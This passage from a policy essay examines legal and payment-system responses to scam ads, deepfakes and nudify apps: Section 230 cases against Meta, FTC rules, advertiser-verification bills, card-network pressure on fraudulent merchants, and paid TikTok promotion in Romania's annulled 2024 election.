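Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, instead based his case on Meta's part in making the ads. Fraudsters had used his image to sell cryptocurrency schemes, and he alleged that Meta had known since 2019. He argued that Meta's ad tools, including AI features, helped create the ads and choose who saw them (Midpage, *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2024). In June 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because it was unclear whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the ads unlawful.

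In March 2026 another judge in the same district went further in Bouck v. Meta, though the plaintiffs later lost the case. They had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock after clicking on ads that seemed to feature Kevin O'Leary, an investor on *Shark Tank*. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, warned that the ruling "should be raising flags in a lot of boardrooms". According to Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the judge reasoned that Meta had taken part by "literally generating" text and images with AI.

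This reasoning makes it legally risky for a platform to supply free generation tools. A platform that offers to turn one ad into 4,000 versions may be liable for all of them. But it can avoid the risk by withholding the tools from buyers it doesn't trust. If a fraudster makes a deepfake with an open-weight model and uploads it, the platform's legal position is much the same as in Calise.

Other plaintiffs are suing over Meta's own conduct. The US Virgin Islands' consumer-affairs commissioner sued Meta there in December 2025, and the Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in a District of Columbia court in April 2026. Santa Clara County sued in May on behalf of the people of California, with allegations that cover Meta's AI tools and the partners who rented accounts to scammers. The plaintiffs can win these cases without a court holding Meta responsible for users' ordinary posts,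 for which Section 230 still firmly protects it from liability. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to reject a suit over posts that allegedly incited violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026).

Even a weak case can now be expensive to defend, because companies that lose a Section 230 argument generally have to wait until the trial court has finished before appealing. The Ninth Circuit ruled this on 10 August in a separate case about social media design, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Meta's appeal in Calise is going ahead because the trial judge gave permission. Cope (2026), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that platforms hosting users'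 speech will face long litigation.

### The FTC's request for comment

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. In February 2024 it proposed extending liability to companies that supply the means to do so. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* explained that a payment processor, for example, could be liable if it knowingly let a scammer collect victims' money. The law firm pointed out that it was hard to predict when the FTC would decide that a company had "reason to know" about the impersonation.

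That standard could work against ad platforms, because Meta's software already estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. A company that scores an advertiser at 80% and keeps selling to it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know. But companies might stop scoring advertisers to avoid liability, and a rule that covered only actual knowledge would give them even more reason to stop.

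In August 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned that companies "burying their head in the sand" about scam ads could face lawsuits and civil penalties (Miller, 2026, *US FTC chair warns social media companies over scam ads*). On 24 September the agency asked for public comment on updating its impersonation rule. It was considering changing the rule or taking other action, but gave no specific proposal (*FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule*, 2026).

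The FTC's notice focuses on ad optimisation, in which the platform predicts which users will respond to an ad and shows it to them. In the FTC's view, platforms profit from this whether or not the buyer is legitimate (MediaPost, *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026). The agency argues that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk" (quoted in Law360, *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*), which amounts to saying that L is too low.

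Section 230 applies to the FTC's civil cases too, so the agency argues that the law protects only passive hosting. That argument relies partly on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show as its own protected expression. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned from Moody that a platform's recommendations are its own speech, not information from somebody else.

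TechFreedom's *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* (2026) replies that publishing has always included choosing what to promote, and that Section 230 explicitly covers picking, filtering and organising content. It notes that only one appeals court has accepted the FTC's view. Berin Szóka, the think tank's president, predicted that even the biggest platforms would "go under" if people could sue them for recommending content.

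TechFreedom is probably right about how most courts read the statute, since Section 230 doesn't distinguish ads from posts. Szóka's prediction is less convincing for ads alone. If Meta had to repay victims $2 for every $1 of its $7 billion in scam ads, it would owe $14 billion, about 7% of its 2025 revenue. That would be painful but survivable, though the bill would rise if scams took more from each victim.

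The FTC can sometimes use existing law to hold companies responsible for deceptive ads that others create. In FTC v. LeadClick Media (2016), a federal appeals court held an affiliate network responsible for fake news sites that promoted weight-loss products. LeadClick had recruited the affiliates, suggested edits to their pages and bought ad space for them, so Section 230 did not protect it. The court upheld an order to pay $11.9 million. The precedent applies more clearly to an agency that helps scammers place ads than to a platform that sells ads through an automated auction.

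A rule could set L high, because a company that knowingly breaks an FTC rule can owe more than $50,000 per violation. If the agency collected $50,000 for one scam ad in 50, the average cost per scam ad would be $1,000, and a $100 ad would face a 10% bar. But the existing impersonation rule took 27 months from advance notice to taking effect, and a new rule at the same pace would take effect in early 2029.

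### Bills on verifying advertisers

Congress could settle the Section 230 question by amending the law. The SAFE TECH Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2021, would have removed the protection for speech that a platform is paid to make available. According to Congress Docket's bill-tracker entry *H.R. 7548*, a newer House bill would prohibit platforms from displaying fraudulent or deceptive commercial ads and cites their inadequate verification of advertisers. The SCAM Act, from Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to verify advertisers.

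Requiring platforms to verify ad buyers is easier to defend than banning fraudulent ads, because a platform can check a buyer without judging the ad. Congress already requires similar checks by online marketplaces, which since June 2023 have had to collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact information of third-party sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year, under the INFORM Consumers Act.

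State laws must avoid conflict with Section 230, and HomeAway v. Santa Monica (2019) suggests how. Santa Monica, California, barred websites from processing bookings for holiday rentals that the owners had not registered with the city. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule because websites could comply by refusing transactions, without monitoring what owners wrote. A state could similarly forbid platforms to take money from unverified advertisers, although a platform would argue that refusing an ad, unlike refusing a booking, is a publisher's decision.

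### The carrier behind the Biden robocalls

Phone carriers already face a duty of this kind. On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received the fake Biden call. The caller ID showed a number belonging to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

When a US carrier puts a call on the network, it attaches a digital signature showing how sure it is of the caller. The highest level means the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Lingo Telecom gave these calls the highest level on its customer's word. Investigators identified the company quickly, and on 6 February the FCC ordered it to stop carrying unlawful robocalls.

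The FCC first proposed a $2 million penalty, but in August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, verify its customers and follow the caller ID rules strictly. New Hampshire's attorney general had estimated 5,000 to 25,000 calls, so the penalty was $40 to $200 a call. Robocalls typically cost a few cents at most, so Lingo's L was thousands of times its m.

The carrier was also easier to hold accountable than the sponsor. Steve Kramer, the consultant who commissioned the calls, said he would not pay the FCC's $6 million fine, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025. Lingo, the carrier, had a business to protect and settled within months.

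The FCC did not need to prove that the voice was fake to penalise Lingo, because the company's breach was vouching for a caller it had not checked. The same rule would apply to a human impersonator, and it works however cheap voice cloning becomes. But Americans receive billions of robocalls a month, and most carriers of unlawful calls never pay a penalty, so the average L is much lower than Lingo's.

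### Over-removal and small platforms

The main objection to liability is that platforms would refuse lawful ads to protect themselves. The Supreme Court recognised this problem in Smith v. California (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents. Booksellers under such a rule would sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books too.

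In the screening example, switching from the strict setting to the looser one caught 8,000 more scams among a million ads, but also flagged 9,310 more honest ads. If each scam ad costs victims $200, the change prevents $1.6 million in losses. It does more good than harm if a wrongly flagged ad costs the advertiser less than about $172. Many small shops would lose less than that from a short pause, but more from a permanent ban. Political ads don't fit this calculation, because nobody can put a price on a candidate's lost chance to reach voters.

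Lawmakers can reduce over-removal by making platforms liable only for what they knew or should have checked, and by requiring them to explain refusals and hear appeals. They can also exempt platforms from liability for ads from buyers they have verified. This would give platforms a reason to pay for verification, but a blanket exemption would leave them no reason to check those buyers' ads. Verified advertisers in Taiwan still broke Meta's rules, so the exemption should end once the platform receives a credible warning.

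The other objection is that liability favours large companies. A compliance programme that costs $2 million a year would take 20% of revenue from a platform that sells $10 million of ads, but 0.001% from Meta. The smaller company may stop selling ads or sell them through Google's network, which would strengthen the firms the rule was meant to discipline. Lawmakers usually respond with a size threshold, like the DSA's 45 million monthly users, but fraudsters can then move to the platforms below it.

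Making platforms repay victims' losses is less lopsided, because a company that sells few scam ads owes little. A single large claim could still bankrupt a small platform, so it would need insurance or a cap on its liability. Insurers might then charge more to platforms that don't verify who buys their ads, as they do to drivers who have had accidents.

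## Cutting off payments

A fraudster who gets an ad past the platform's checks still has to collect money from the people who respond to it. Payment firms can refuse to handle that money, even if they never see the ad and no court holds the platform responsible for it.

### How a card payment works

When a customer pays by card, the merchant sends the card details to its bank (the acquiring bank), usually through a processor, a company that connects sellers to the card system. The acquiring bank sends a request over the card network to the bank that issued the card (the issuing bank). If the issuing bank approves, it usually transfers the money to the acquiring bank within about a day, and the acquiring bank pays the merchant.

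The issuing bank can decline a single charge. The processor or the acquiring bank can close the merchant's account, which stops every sale through it. The card network deals mainly with banks, and it can fine an acquiring bank or expel it for keeping a bad merchant.

Acquiring banks also risk their own money, because they must cover the refund if a customer disputes a charge after the merchant has disappeared. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reported that an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales for card processing, while a high-risk seller could pay 10% or more. The bank commonly held back another 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller accused of a crime could lose all of it.

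In an ad scam, the fraudster is first a customer and then a merchant.

| | Misuser pays for ads | Victims or customers pay the misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The ad platform | The misuser, or a company fronting for them |
| What the misuser needs | A working card | A merchant account |
| Time to replace it | Often minutes | Days or weeks |
| Misuse it covers | Anything that runs as an ad | Only misuse that charges somebody |

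Blocking a fraudster's card does little, because another card is easy to get. A card network could instead put pressure on the company that sells the ads. According to Payment Expert (2025), card brands put pressure on the advertising arm of MindGeek, which then owned the pornography site Pornhub, in 2022. They are unlikely to do the same to Meta, because millions of honest advertisers would lose their usual way to pay.

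### Why spammers had so few banks

Email spam is a good test of whether payment controls work when messages cost almost nothing to send. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the message to the bank account in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the websites, and grouped the pages by design and content. Most of the shops selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software belonged to 45 affiliate programmes and brands, which supplied the websites and goods and paid spammers a commission.

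The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card each time, and 76 were authorised. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identified 13 acquiring banks behind the sales. Three of these banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, measured by the volume of spam. That figure assumes that all the shops in one programme used the same bank, which the purchases supported with two exceptions.

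Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One registrar had sold almost 40% of the domain names, and one Romanian company hosted more than 10% of the web servers. But spammers could easily replace their domains and servers. A domain cost under $1 in bulk, and criminals sold access to hacked computers in Asia, which could relay a website's traffic, for $5 to $10 per thousand.

A merchant account was much harder to replace. The bank, the processor and the card network all had to approve a new merchant, and the researchers found no provider that would open an account in under five days. Few of the world's thousands of banks would knowingly accept such sellers. Over the next four months many programmes changed banks, but they mostly moved within the same small group, and the researchers saw only one new bank.

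One proposal is for American issuing banks to refuse certain kinds of payment to blacklisted acquiring banks. Test purchases could update the blacklist faster than sellers could open new accounts.

### What happened when brand owners complained

Owners of drug and software brands used a different method. They bought a fake, used the payment record to identify the merchant account that received the money, and complained to the card network, which then warned the acquiring bank. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the bank could contest the complaint, but otherwise had to stop the sales or face rising fines. A manager of one pharmacy programme wrote that fines of $25,000 for every domain selling brands such as Viagra had begun "raining down" in November 2011.

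McCoy and colleagues tracked 40 programmes for two years, placing 429 successful orders, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. After a complaint, the merchant account nearly always went out of use within 30 days. The researchers then examined what happened to their next order with the same programme.

| Next order after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, drugs (32) | Complaint, software (16) |
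|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints mostly pushed drug sellers to another bank instead of out of business. The 38% figure for software is more encouraging, but it represents only six accounts, and sellers sometimes refused orders because they suspected a test. The table also leaves out the cost of switching banks. Sellers lost sales while they looked for a new bank and probably forfeited the money the old one had held back, in many cases more than $1 million.

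The software sellers did worse because one large manufacturer targeted every new account they opened. One programme told its affiliates that it was closing until it found new processing, and a forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software). Two programmes kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about fakes of its products.

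The drug sellers had more ways to adapt. Some replaced the name Viagra with the drug's generic name, so that they no longer infringed a trademark. Others mislabelled their sales as cosmetics or groceries. The share of drug sales with a wrong category code rose from about 10% in 2010 to about 70% by the end of the study. One software programme ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Some drug sellers asked new customers for a copy of their driving licence to keep out test buyers, but an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were then completed.

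Sellers who lost card payments tried bank debits, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who worked on both studies, wrote in a comment on the Krebs article that sales then fell about tenfold because American customers would not use unfamiliar methods. A fall that size would leave the illustrative scam campaign with $2,000 from victims after spending $10,000 on ads. Making thousands more versions of the ad for free would not give victims an easier way to pay.

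Savage named two exceptions. Frightened people, such as ransomware victims, will learn a new payment method if they have to, and so will people who badly want what the seller offers, such as buyers of the opioid oxycodone.

### Nudify apps' ads and customers

Nudify apps buy ads and charge their users. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps, to stop it advertising on Meta's platforms (Insurance Journal, 2025). Meta alleged that the company had run more than 87,000 ads through at least 170 business accounts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta sues Joy Timeline HK over alleged abuse of ad rules*. Meta would have had to check roughly one account for every 500 ads.

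The lawsuit did not end the trade. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, of which at least 9,156 had run since 10 September. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found another 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December. Some of the ads led to services that never delivered the images, which suggests that ordinary scammers had joined in.

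The advertisers also learned to hide what they were selling. Patane's report for the research company Graphika, *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, found four networks of Facebook pages running nudify ads between August 2025 and March 2026. The ads promised "spicy" or "sultry" videos instead of mentioning undressing, and some linked sites contained code to hide them from automated checks. One network advertised four different services, so it may have been working for hire.

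Refusing these ads would still cut off only a small part of the apps' customers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites with more than 40 million combined monthly visitors. The ten busiest received 161 million visits in three months, only 2.7% of them from display ads. Counting every visit from Facebook and Instagram as an ad click would raise that share to about 3.3%. More than half of the visits were direct, and a quarter came from ordinary search results. Payment controls apply to paying customers however they reached the site.

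Most of the sites give away a few images and then sell credits or subscriptions. An image costs as little as 10 cents in credits, and a subscription costs $10 to $20 a month. If one in a hundred of the 40 million monthly visitors spent $10, the sites would take in $4 million a month, though the actual share of paying visitors isn't public. One service claims its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, a figure Patane could not confirm.

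### How the sites get paid

Payment firms have banned nudify services for years, but the services have got around the bans. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced a network that included Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify sites, and found that the network disguised its business from payment firms. CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says* reported that Clothoff sent customers' payments through websites that pretended to sell flowers or photography lessons. PayPal had banned Clothoff and closed the accounts of these sites when it found them, but Clothoff often created new ones.

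The spam sellers had used the same trick with the car-rental agency. AI now makes it easier, because a fraudster can generate a plausible flower shop, with photographs and customer reviews, in minutes. Clothoff also invented a chief executive, and a Bellingcat researcher believes AI generated the portrait. A processor that approves merchants by looking at their websites is therefore easier to fool than in 2011, though one that checks bank records, stock or deliveries isn't much easier to fool.

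The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found signs of Stripe, Square or PayPal on dozens of the 181 sites, though it did not check whether the payments worked. On the 28 sites it examined more closely, the card options ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees a familiar card checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency, and the banks may see only a payment to the intermediary. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, found that some of the 85 sites in a similar survey used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram to take card payments, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

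This arrangement moves the bottleneck to the intermediary. An intermediary that accepts cards also needs an acquiring bank, and a card network could fine that bank, as Visa did over fake Viagra. But the intermediary also has lawful customers, so cutting it off entirely would do more damage than closing a fake flower shop.

Two other payment methods are harder for card networks to spot. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app Telegram can buy through Apple or Google. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruited "dealers", who accepted money from customers through apps such as Venmo, Cash App and Zelle and passed it on, so the payments looked much like transfers between friends. The site advertised that dealers could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

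Sites probably wouldn't go to this trouble if most of their customers were willing to buy cryptocurrency themselves. Some customers evidently are, since the Institute for Strategic Dialogue judged cryptocurrency to be the sites' preferred payment method in many cases. Nudify customers probably fall between Savage's Viagra buyers and oxycodone buyers, so losing card payments would reduce the sites' sales but might not close them.

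### The attorneys general's letter and what followed

In August 2025, attorneys general from 44 states and three US territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked the firms how they identified and cut off sellers of deepfake sexual images and of the tools that make them, and to commit to doing more. They cited earlier cases in which payment firms had acted, including Visa and Mastercard cutting off Pornhub in December 2020 (Fortune, *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub*, 2020).

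The attorneys general made no legal threat, and they had little law to rely on. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images shared without consent within 48 hours of a report, but Payment Expert noted that it puts no specific duties on payment networks.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed the 181 sites seven months after the letter, so the sites could still collect money. In May 2026 UltraViolet (2026), a women's rights group, and 53 other organisations told the attorneys general that payment processors had ignored their requests. They gave little detail about payments, though, and mainly asked for legal action against Apple and Google over their app stores.

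In an app store, Apple or Google usually collects the customer's money and keeps 15% to 30% before paying the developer, so each has as much power over an app's income as an acquiring bank has over a shop's. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photos. The apps had earned $117 million, so Apple and Google would have kept roughly $18 million to $35 million. They had been downloaded 705 million times, which suggests that many people used them for something else. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a later figure of $3.9 billion in revenue, but that includes general-purpose apps such as the chatbot Grok, so it gives little idea of what nudify features earn.

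Apple removed 27 of the apps and Google 31, though Google later restored many. Both stores also ran paid ads for nudify apps in their search results. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that San Francisco sent the companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July 2026. By June the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could no longer find nudify apps with the search terms that had worked in March. But Sherman, a campaign director at UltraViolet, wrote in December that the stores still hosted more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes.

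The brand owners' complaints were more effective than the attorneys general's letter because they identified particular accounts and came with the threat of fines. An attorney general's office could do the same by buying credits on a nudify site, without making any images, and sending the payment record to the card network. Card networks already forbid merchants to sell anything illegal in the customer's country, which should make complaints easier in the EU, where a ban on nudify apps took effect on 2 December 2026. Elsewhere, a site may argue that its tool is legal and only some uses are illegal. Someone would also have to keep paying for test purchases, as the software manufacturer did.

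### Civitai and the supply of models

Payment firms have also put pressure on sites that share the models behind such images. On Civitai, people share AI image models and buy a currency called Buzz to generate pictures. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, the site lost its card processor in May 2025, and from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships by card. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency to keep taking payments.

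Its rival Tensor.Art, citing pressure from payment processors, then temporarily restricted models and posts involving pornography or real celebrities, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported. The two cases show that a processor can change what a large, open business allows, because the business has other income to protect, which a site that sells only AI undressing does not.

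Payment processors also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, researchers have found nearly 35,000 customised models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. Anyone who has a copy of one can use it or post it elsewhere without paying.

### The FTC's case against Nuvei

The FTC can sue payment processors that help merchants commit fraud. *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (September 2026) describes the agency's case against the processor Nuvei. The FTC alleged that Nuvei had handled more than $30 million for Reimage, a tech-support scam, even though Nuvei's own staff had called the business "very bad". It also alleged that Nuvei had helped the scammers avoid the card networks' fraud checks.

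Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million to consumers and to follow strict rules on checking its merchants. It can no longer process payments for tech-support sellers that use telemarketing or pop-up ads, or for merchants on Mastercard's high-risk list.

At a 10% fee, similar to the rates McCoy and colleagues reported for high-risk sellers, a processor would have earned $3 million on $30 million in sales, before its own costs. A payment of $4.85 million exceeds that, but a processor that expected to keep the $3 million would still profit on average unless its chance of getting caught was above about 62%. The restrictions on future business and the risk of losing access to the card networks add to the deterrent.

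Ferguson and Meador argued that processors should be liable only if they knew about the fraud, should have known, or deliberately avoided finding out. If processors were liable for every bad merchant, they would accept only well-established ones, and new businesses would struggle to take cards. Liability similarly pushes ad platforms to remove legitimate ads. But processors can less easily claim ignorance than ad platforms can, because the card networks already require them to check each merchant's identity and monitor how many customers dispute its charges. They also publish nothing, so Section 230 gives them no obvious defence.

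### Lawful businesses that lose their payments

In July 2025 Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, removed some sexual games. Its owner, Valve, said that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying other games too, according to The Post Millennial's *Visa, Mastercard threaten to stop providing payment services for Steam, Itch.io*. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment firms to act over games that depicted rape and incest. The smaller shop Itch.io hid all its pornographic games from search, including those that depicted neither, to "protect core payment infrastructure".

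Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) included Valve's answer that Mastercard had dealt with the processors and banks instead of with Valve, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. A developer whose game disappeared could therefore complain to the shop, the processor or the network, and each could say another was responsible.

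A shop that Visa and Mastercard both refuse cannot easily switch to another card network. This weakens the campaigners' argument, reported in Biometric Update's *Should payment processors dictate online safety compliance*, that a payment firm may choose its customers according to its values.

People who work in the adult industry have faced this problem for longer. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that in a survey by their trade association, nearly a quarter of workers and businesses said the payment processor Stripe had banned them. It also reports that Stripe was earning money from AI sites that used performers' images without their consent. Banning a whole category of business can hurt those that describe their work accurately more than those that lie about it.

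Government pressure on banks has also cut off lawful businesses. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks and processors that handled payments for suspected fraudsters. Payday lenders and other lawful businesses complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble. A banking regulator had listed firearm and fireworks sellers alongside Ponzi schemes as high-risk merchants, and it withdrew the list in 2014. The department ended the operation in 2017.

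President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, on fair access to banking, cited the operation as an example of what regulators must not do. It told them to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to refuse customers, and to look for banks that had turned away lawful businesses for political reasons. The attorneys general sent their letter 15 days later, so payment firms faced federal pressure to refuse fewer customers and state pressure to refuse more. A firm can satisfy both by cutting off only sellers that break the law, but it must then identify them.

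A merchant that loses its account by mistake has few ways to get it back. Processors' contracts usually let them end the relationship at short notice. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that acquiring banks have dropped for misconduct, and other banks check it before accepting a new customer. An entry normally stays for five years, and generally only the bank that made it can have it removed. Nuvei's settlement gives this private list more force by barring Nuvei from serving the merchants on it. Requiring banks to give a reason, and letting merchants appeal to somebody other than the bank that listed them, would reduce the harm from mistakes. Fraudsters could appeal too, but they would have to show that they sell what they claim to sell.

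### Bank transfers, cryptocurrency and misuse that charges nobody

Investment scams are harder to cut off than spam shops because many victims never use a card. A victim who sends a bank transfer cannot dispute it through a card network, and no card network can fine the receiving bank. That bank can close the fraudster's account, but fraudsters also use accounts that belong to other people. The UK requires sending and receiving firms to split the cost of refunds, which gives receiving banks a reason to look for such accounts.

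Cryptocurrency goes from the victim's digital wallet to the fraudster's without passing through a bank, and nobody can reverse the payment. But the victim usually has to buy the coins first, so a bank or an exchange can still question or delay the purchase. Fraudsters probably wouldn't see the tenfold drop in sales that Savage described, because a caller can talk the victim through each step. The call centres in the leaked files took thousands of dollars from the average victim, enough to pay staff to spend a long time coaching each one.

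Other misusers aren't selling anything. A campaign that fakes an opponent's statements wants votes, and Doppelganger's operators wanted to weaken support for Ukraine. Payment firms could cut off a candidate's donations, but a bank that did so over a misleading ad would influence the election more than the ad did. The remaining option is to block payments for the ads, which Meta kept accepting from Doppelganger's operators even after the EU had sanctioned the agency behind them.

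Some misuse involves no payment. A teenager can make a fake nude from a classmate's photo with a site's free trial or with an open-weight model at home. Ken Paxton's deepfake of Talarico was an ordinary post on X, so banks had no payment to refuse.

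## Paid creators, hired accounts and unpaid reach

Besides buying ads or posting for free, as Paxton did, a sponsor can pay popular creators to praise a candidate or buy fake accounts that make a post look popular. Ad review, ad libraries and identity checks on ad buyers don't cover either purchase, because the platform hasn't sold an ad.

### Gifts to TikTok creators in Romania

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his campaign ran on TikTok, which does not accept paid political ads. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, and Nicușor Dan won the rerun in May 2025.

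Money can still reach political creators on TikTok through gifts. Viewers buy virtual coins for slightly over one US cent each and spend them on animations that cross the screen during a live stream (Weinglass, 2026, *Did Romania's "King of TikTok" Really Sway a Presidential Election?*). A "lion" costs 30,000 coins and a "universe" 44,999. The creator can cash in a gift for about half of what the viewer paid, and TikTok keeps the rest.

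The most prominent gift-giver in Romania was Bogdan Peșchir, a cryptocurrency trader who used the name "bogpr". Prosecutors indicted him in October 2026 for bribing voters (Pușcaș, 2026, *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters*). They allege that he sent 868 gifts worth $251,065 to 105 users and made six cryptocurrency transfers worth $39,160 to two people. The gifts average about $2,400 per user, of which each user would have kept about $1,200.

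Official estimates of his payments have varied widely. Intelligence records quoted by RFE/RL put his payments to accounts promoting Georgescu at $381,000 in the month before the vote. After his arrest in March 2025, prosecutors accused him of 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000 over about ten months, according to VSquare. The indictment covers only 13 October to 27 November 2024 and puts the total at $290,225. The shorter period helps explain the drop from $879,000, but it doesn't explain why the total is lower than the intelligence figure, since it includes the whole month covered by those records. Either the prosecutors left out at least $90,000 that the intelligence services had counted, or the earlier count was wrong.

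According to the prosecutors, Peșchir paid influencers to support Georgescu and disguised the payments as rewards for performing in long live streams. They say he also gave gifts to viewers who declared their support, until users came to believe that voting for Georgescu would earn them something.

Peșchir denies wrongdoing, and his messages can support either side. He wrote to one acquaintance that he was doing everything he could to give Georgescu exposure. Mediafax's *L-ai plătit pe Makaveli?* (2026) reports that when somebody asked whether he had paid a creator called Makaveli, he answered "Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok", roughly "checkmate on TikTok". But he told another creator, who had offered to rally voters, "There is no plan to pay anyone". That creator received gifts worth $4,207. Police found searches for "election bribery" on Peșchir's computer, and he says he made them to stay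 within the law. His lawyer says he also tipped supporters of rival candidates.

The charge makes the case harder to prove because prosecutors have to show that Peșchir meant to buy votes, while the conduct they describe looks more like undeclared campaign advertising. They have not established where his money came from, but the charges don't depend on its source.

### Who else paid, and what remains in dispute

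A rival party also paid for videos that ended up helping Georgescu. The Romanian outlet Snoop found that the National Liberal Party had hired the agency Kensington Communications (cited in Kroet, 2024, *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*). About 130 influencers received a script on the qualities of a future president, and some wrote Georgescu's name in the comments. The videos got 2.4 million views. Kensington said it would file a criminal complaint over the possible diversion of its campaign.

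The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) seems to describe the same campaign in its account of FameUp, a marketplace for hiring influencers. Creators there earned between 390 lei (about €78) and €1,000 a post, and the money arrived in virtual wallets that did not show its source. Several creators disclosed a paid partnership, but they could do so honestly and still be unable to tell viewers who was paying.

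If each of the 130 influencers made one post at those rates, the campaign paid them about €10,000 to €130,000 in total, or 0.4 to 5.4 euro cents a view. That is around the price of the Facebook ads in earlier examples, so a sponsor would lose little by switching from ads to creators.

The evidence for fake accounts is weaker. Romanian intelligence alleged that some 25,000 TikTok accounts had boosted Georgescu, but TikTok told the European Commission that it had neither found nor received any evidence of such a network. The House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff wrote *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) to attack the DSA, but the report quotes TikTok's submission. TikTok did remove a network of 78 accounts promoting Georgescu, which had 1,781 followers, according to EDMO. A Romanian telecoms official told Weinglass that the 25,000 accounts had imitated real phones with separate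 internet addresses. If so, TikTok could have missed them.

The government now justifies the annulment on grounds of money and disclosure. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment* (Rachieru, 2026) lists its three grounds: opaque use of algorithms helped by opaque funding, unlabelled election advertising, and a declaration of zero spending. The presidency admitted that the court's evidence was incomplete when it ruled, but maintains that later checks confirmed it. On 27 November 2026, Dan said that Russian influence was not the reason for the annulment, according to *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (Nitu, 2026).

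Nobody has shown how many votes the payments changed. The presidency points out that Georgescu polled at 3% two weeks before he won 23%. Paid promotion could explain that jump, but so could a late surge of protest voters, and the runner-up had also campaigned against the political establishment. Prosecutors published a report in September 2025 on a Russian-linked operation with more than 2,000 Facebook pages and AI-generated content. According to Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election*, neither that report nor the court's ruling shows an effect on voting.

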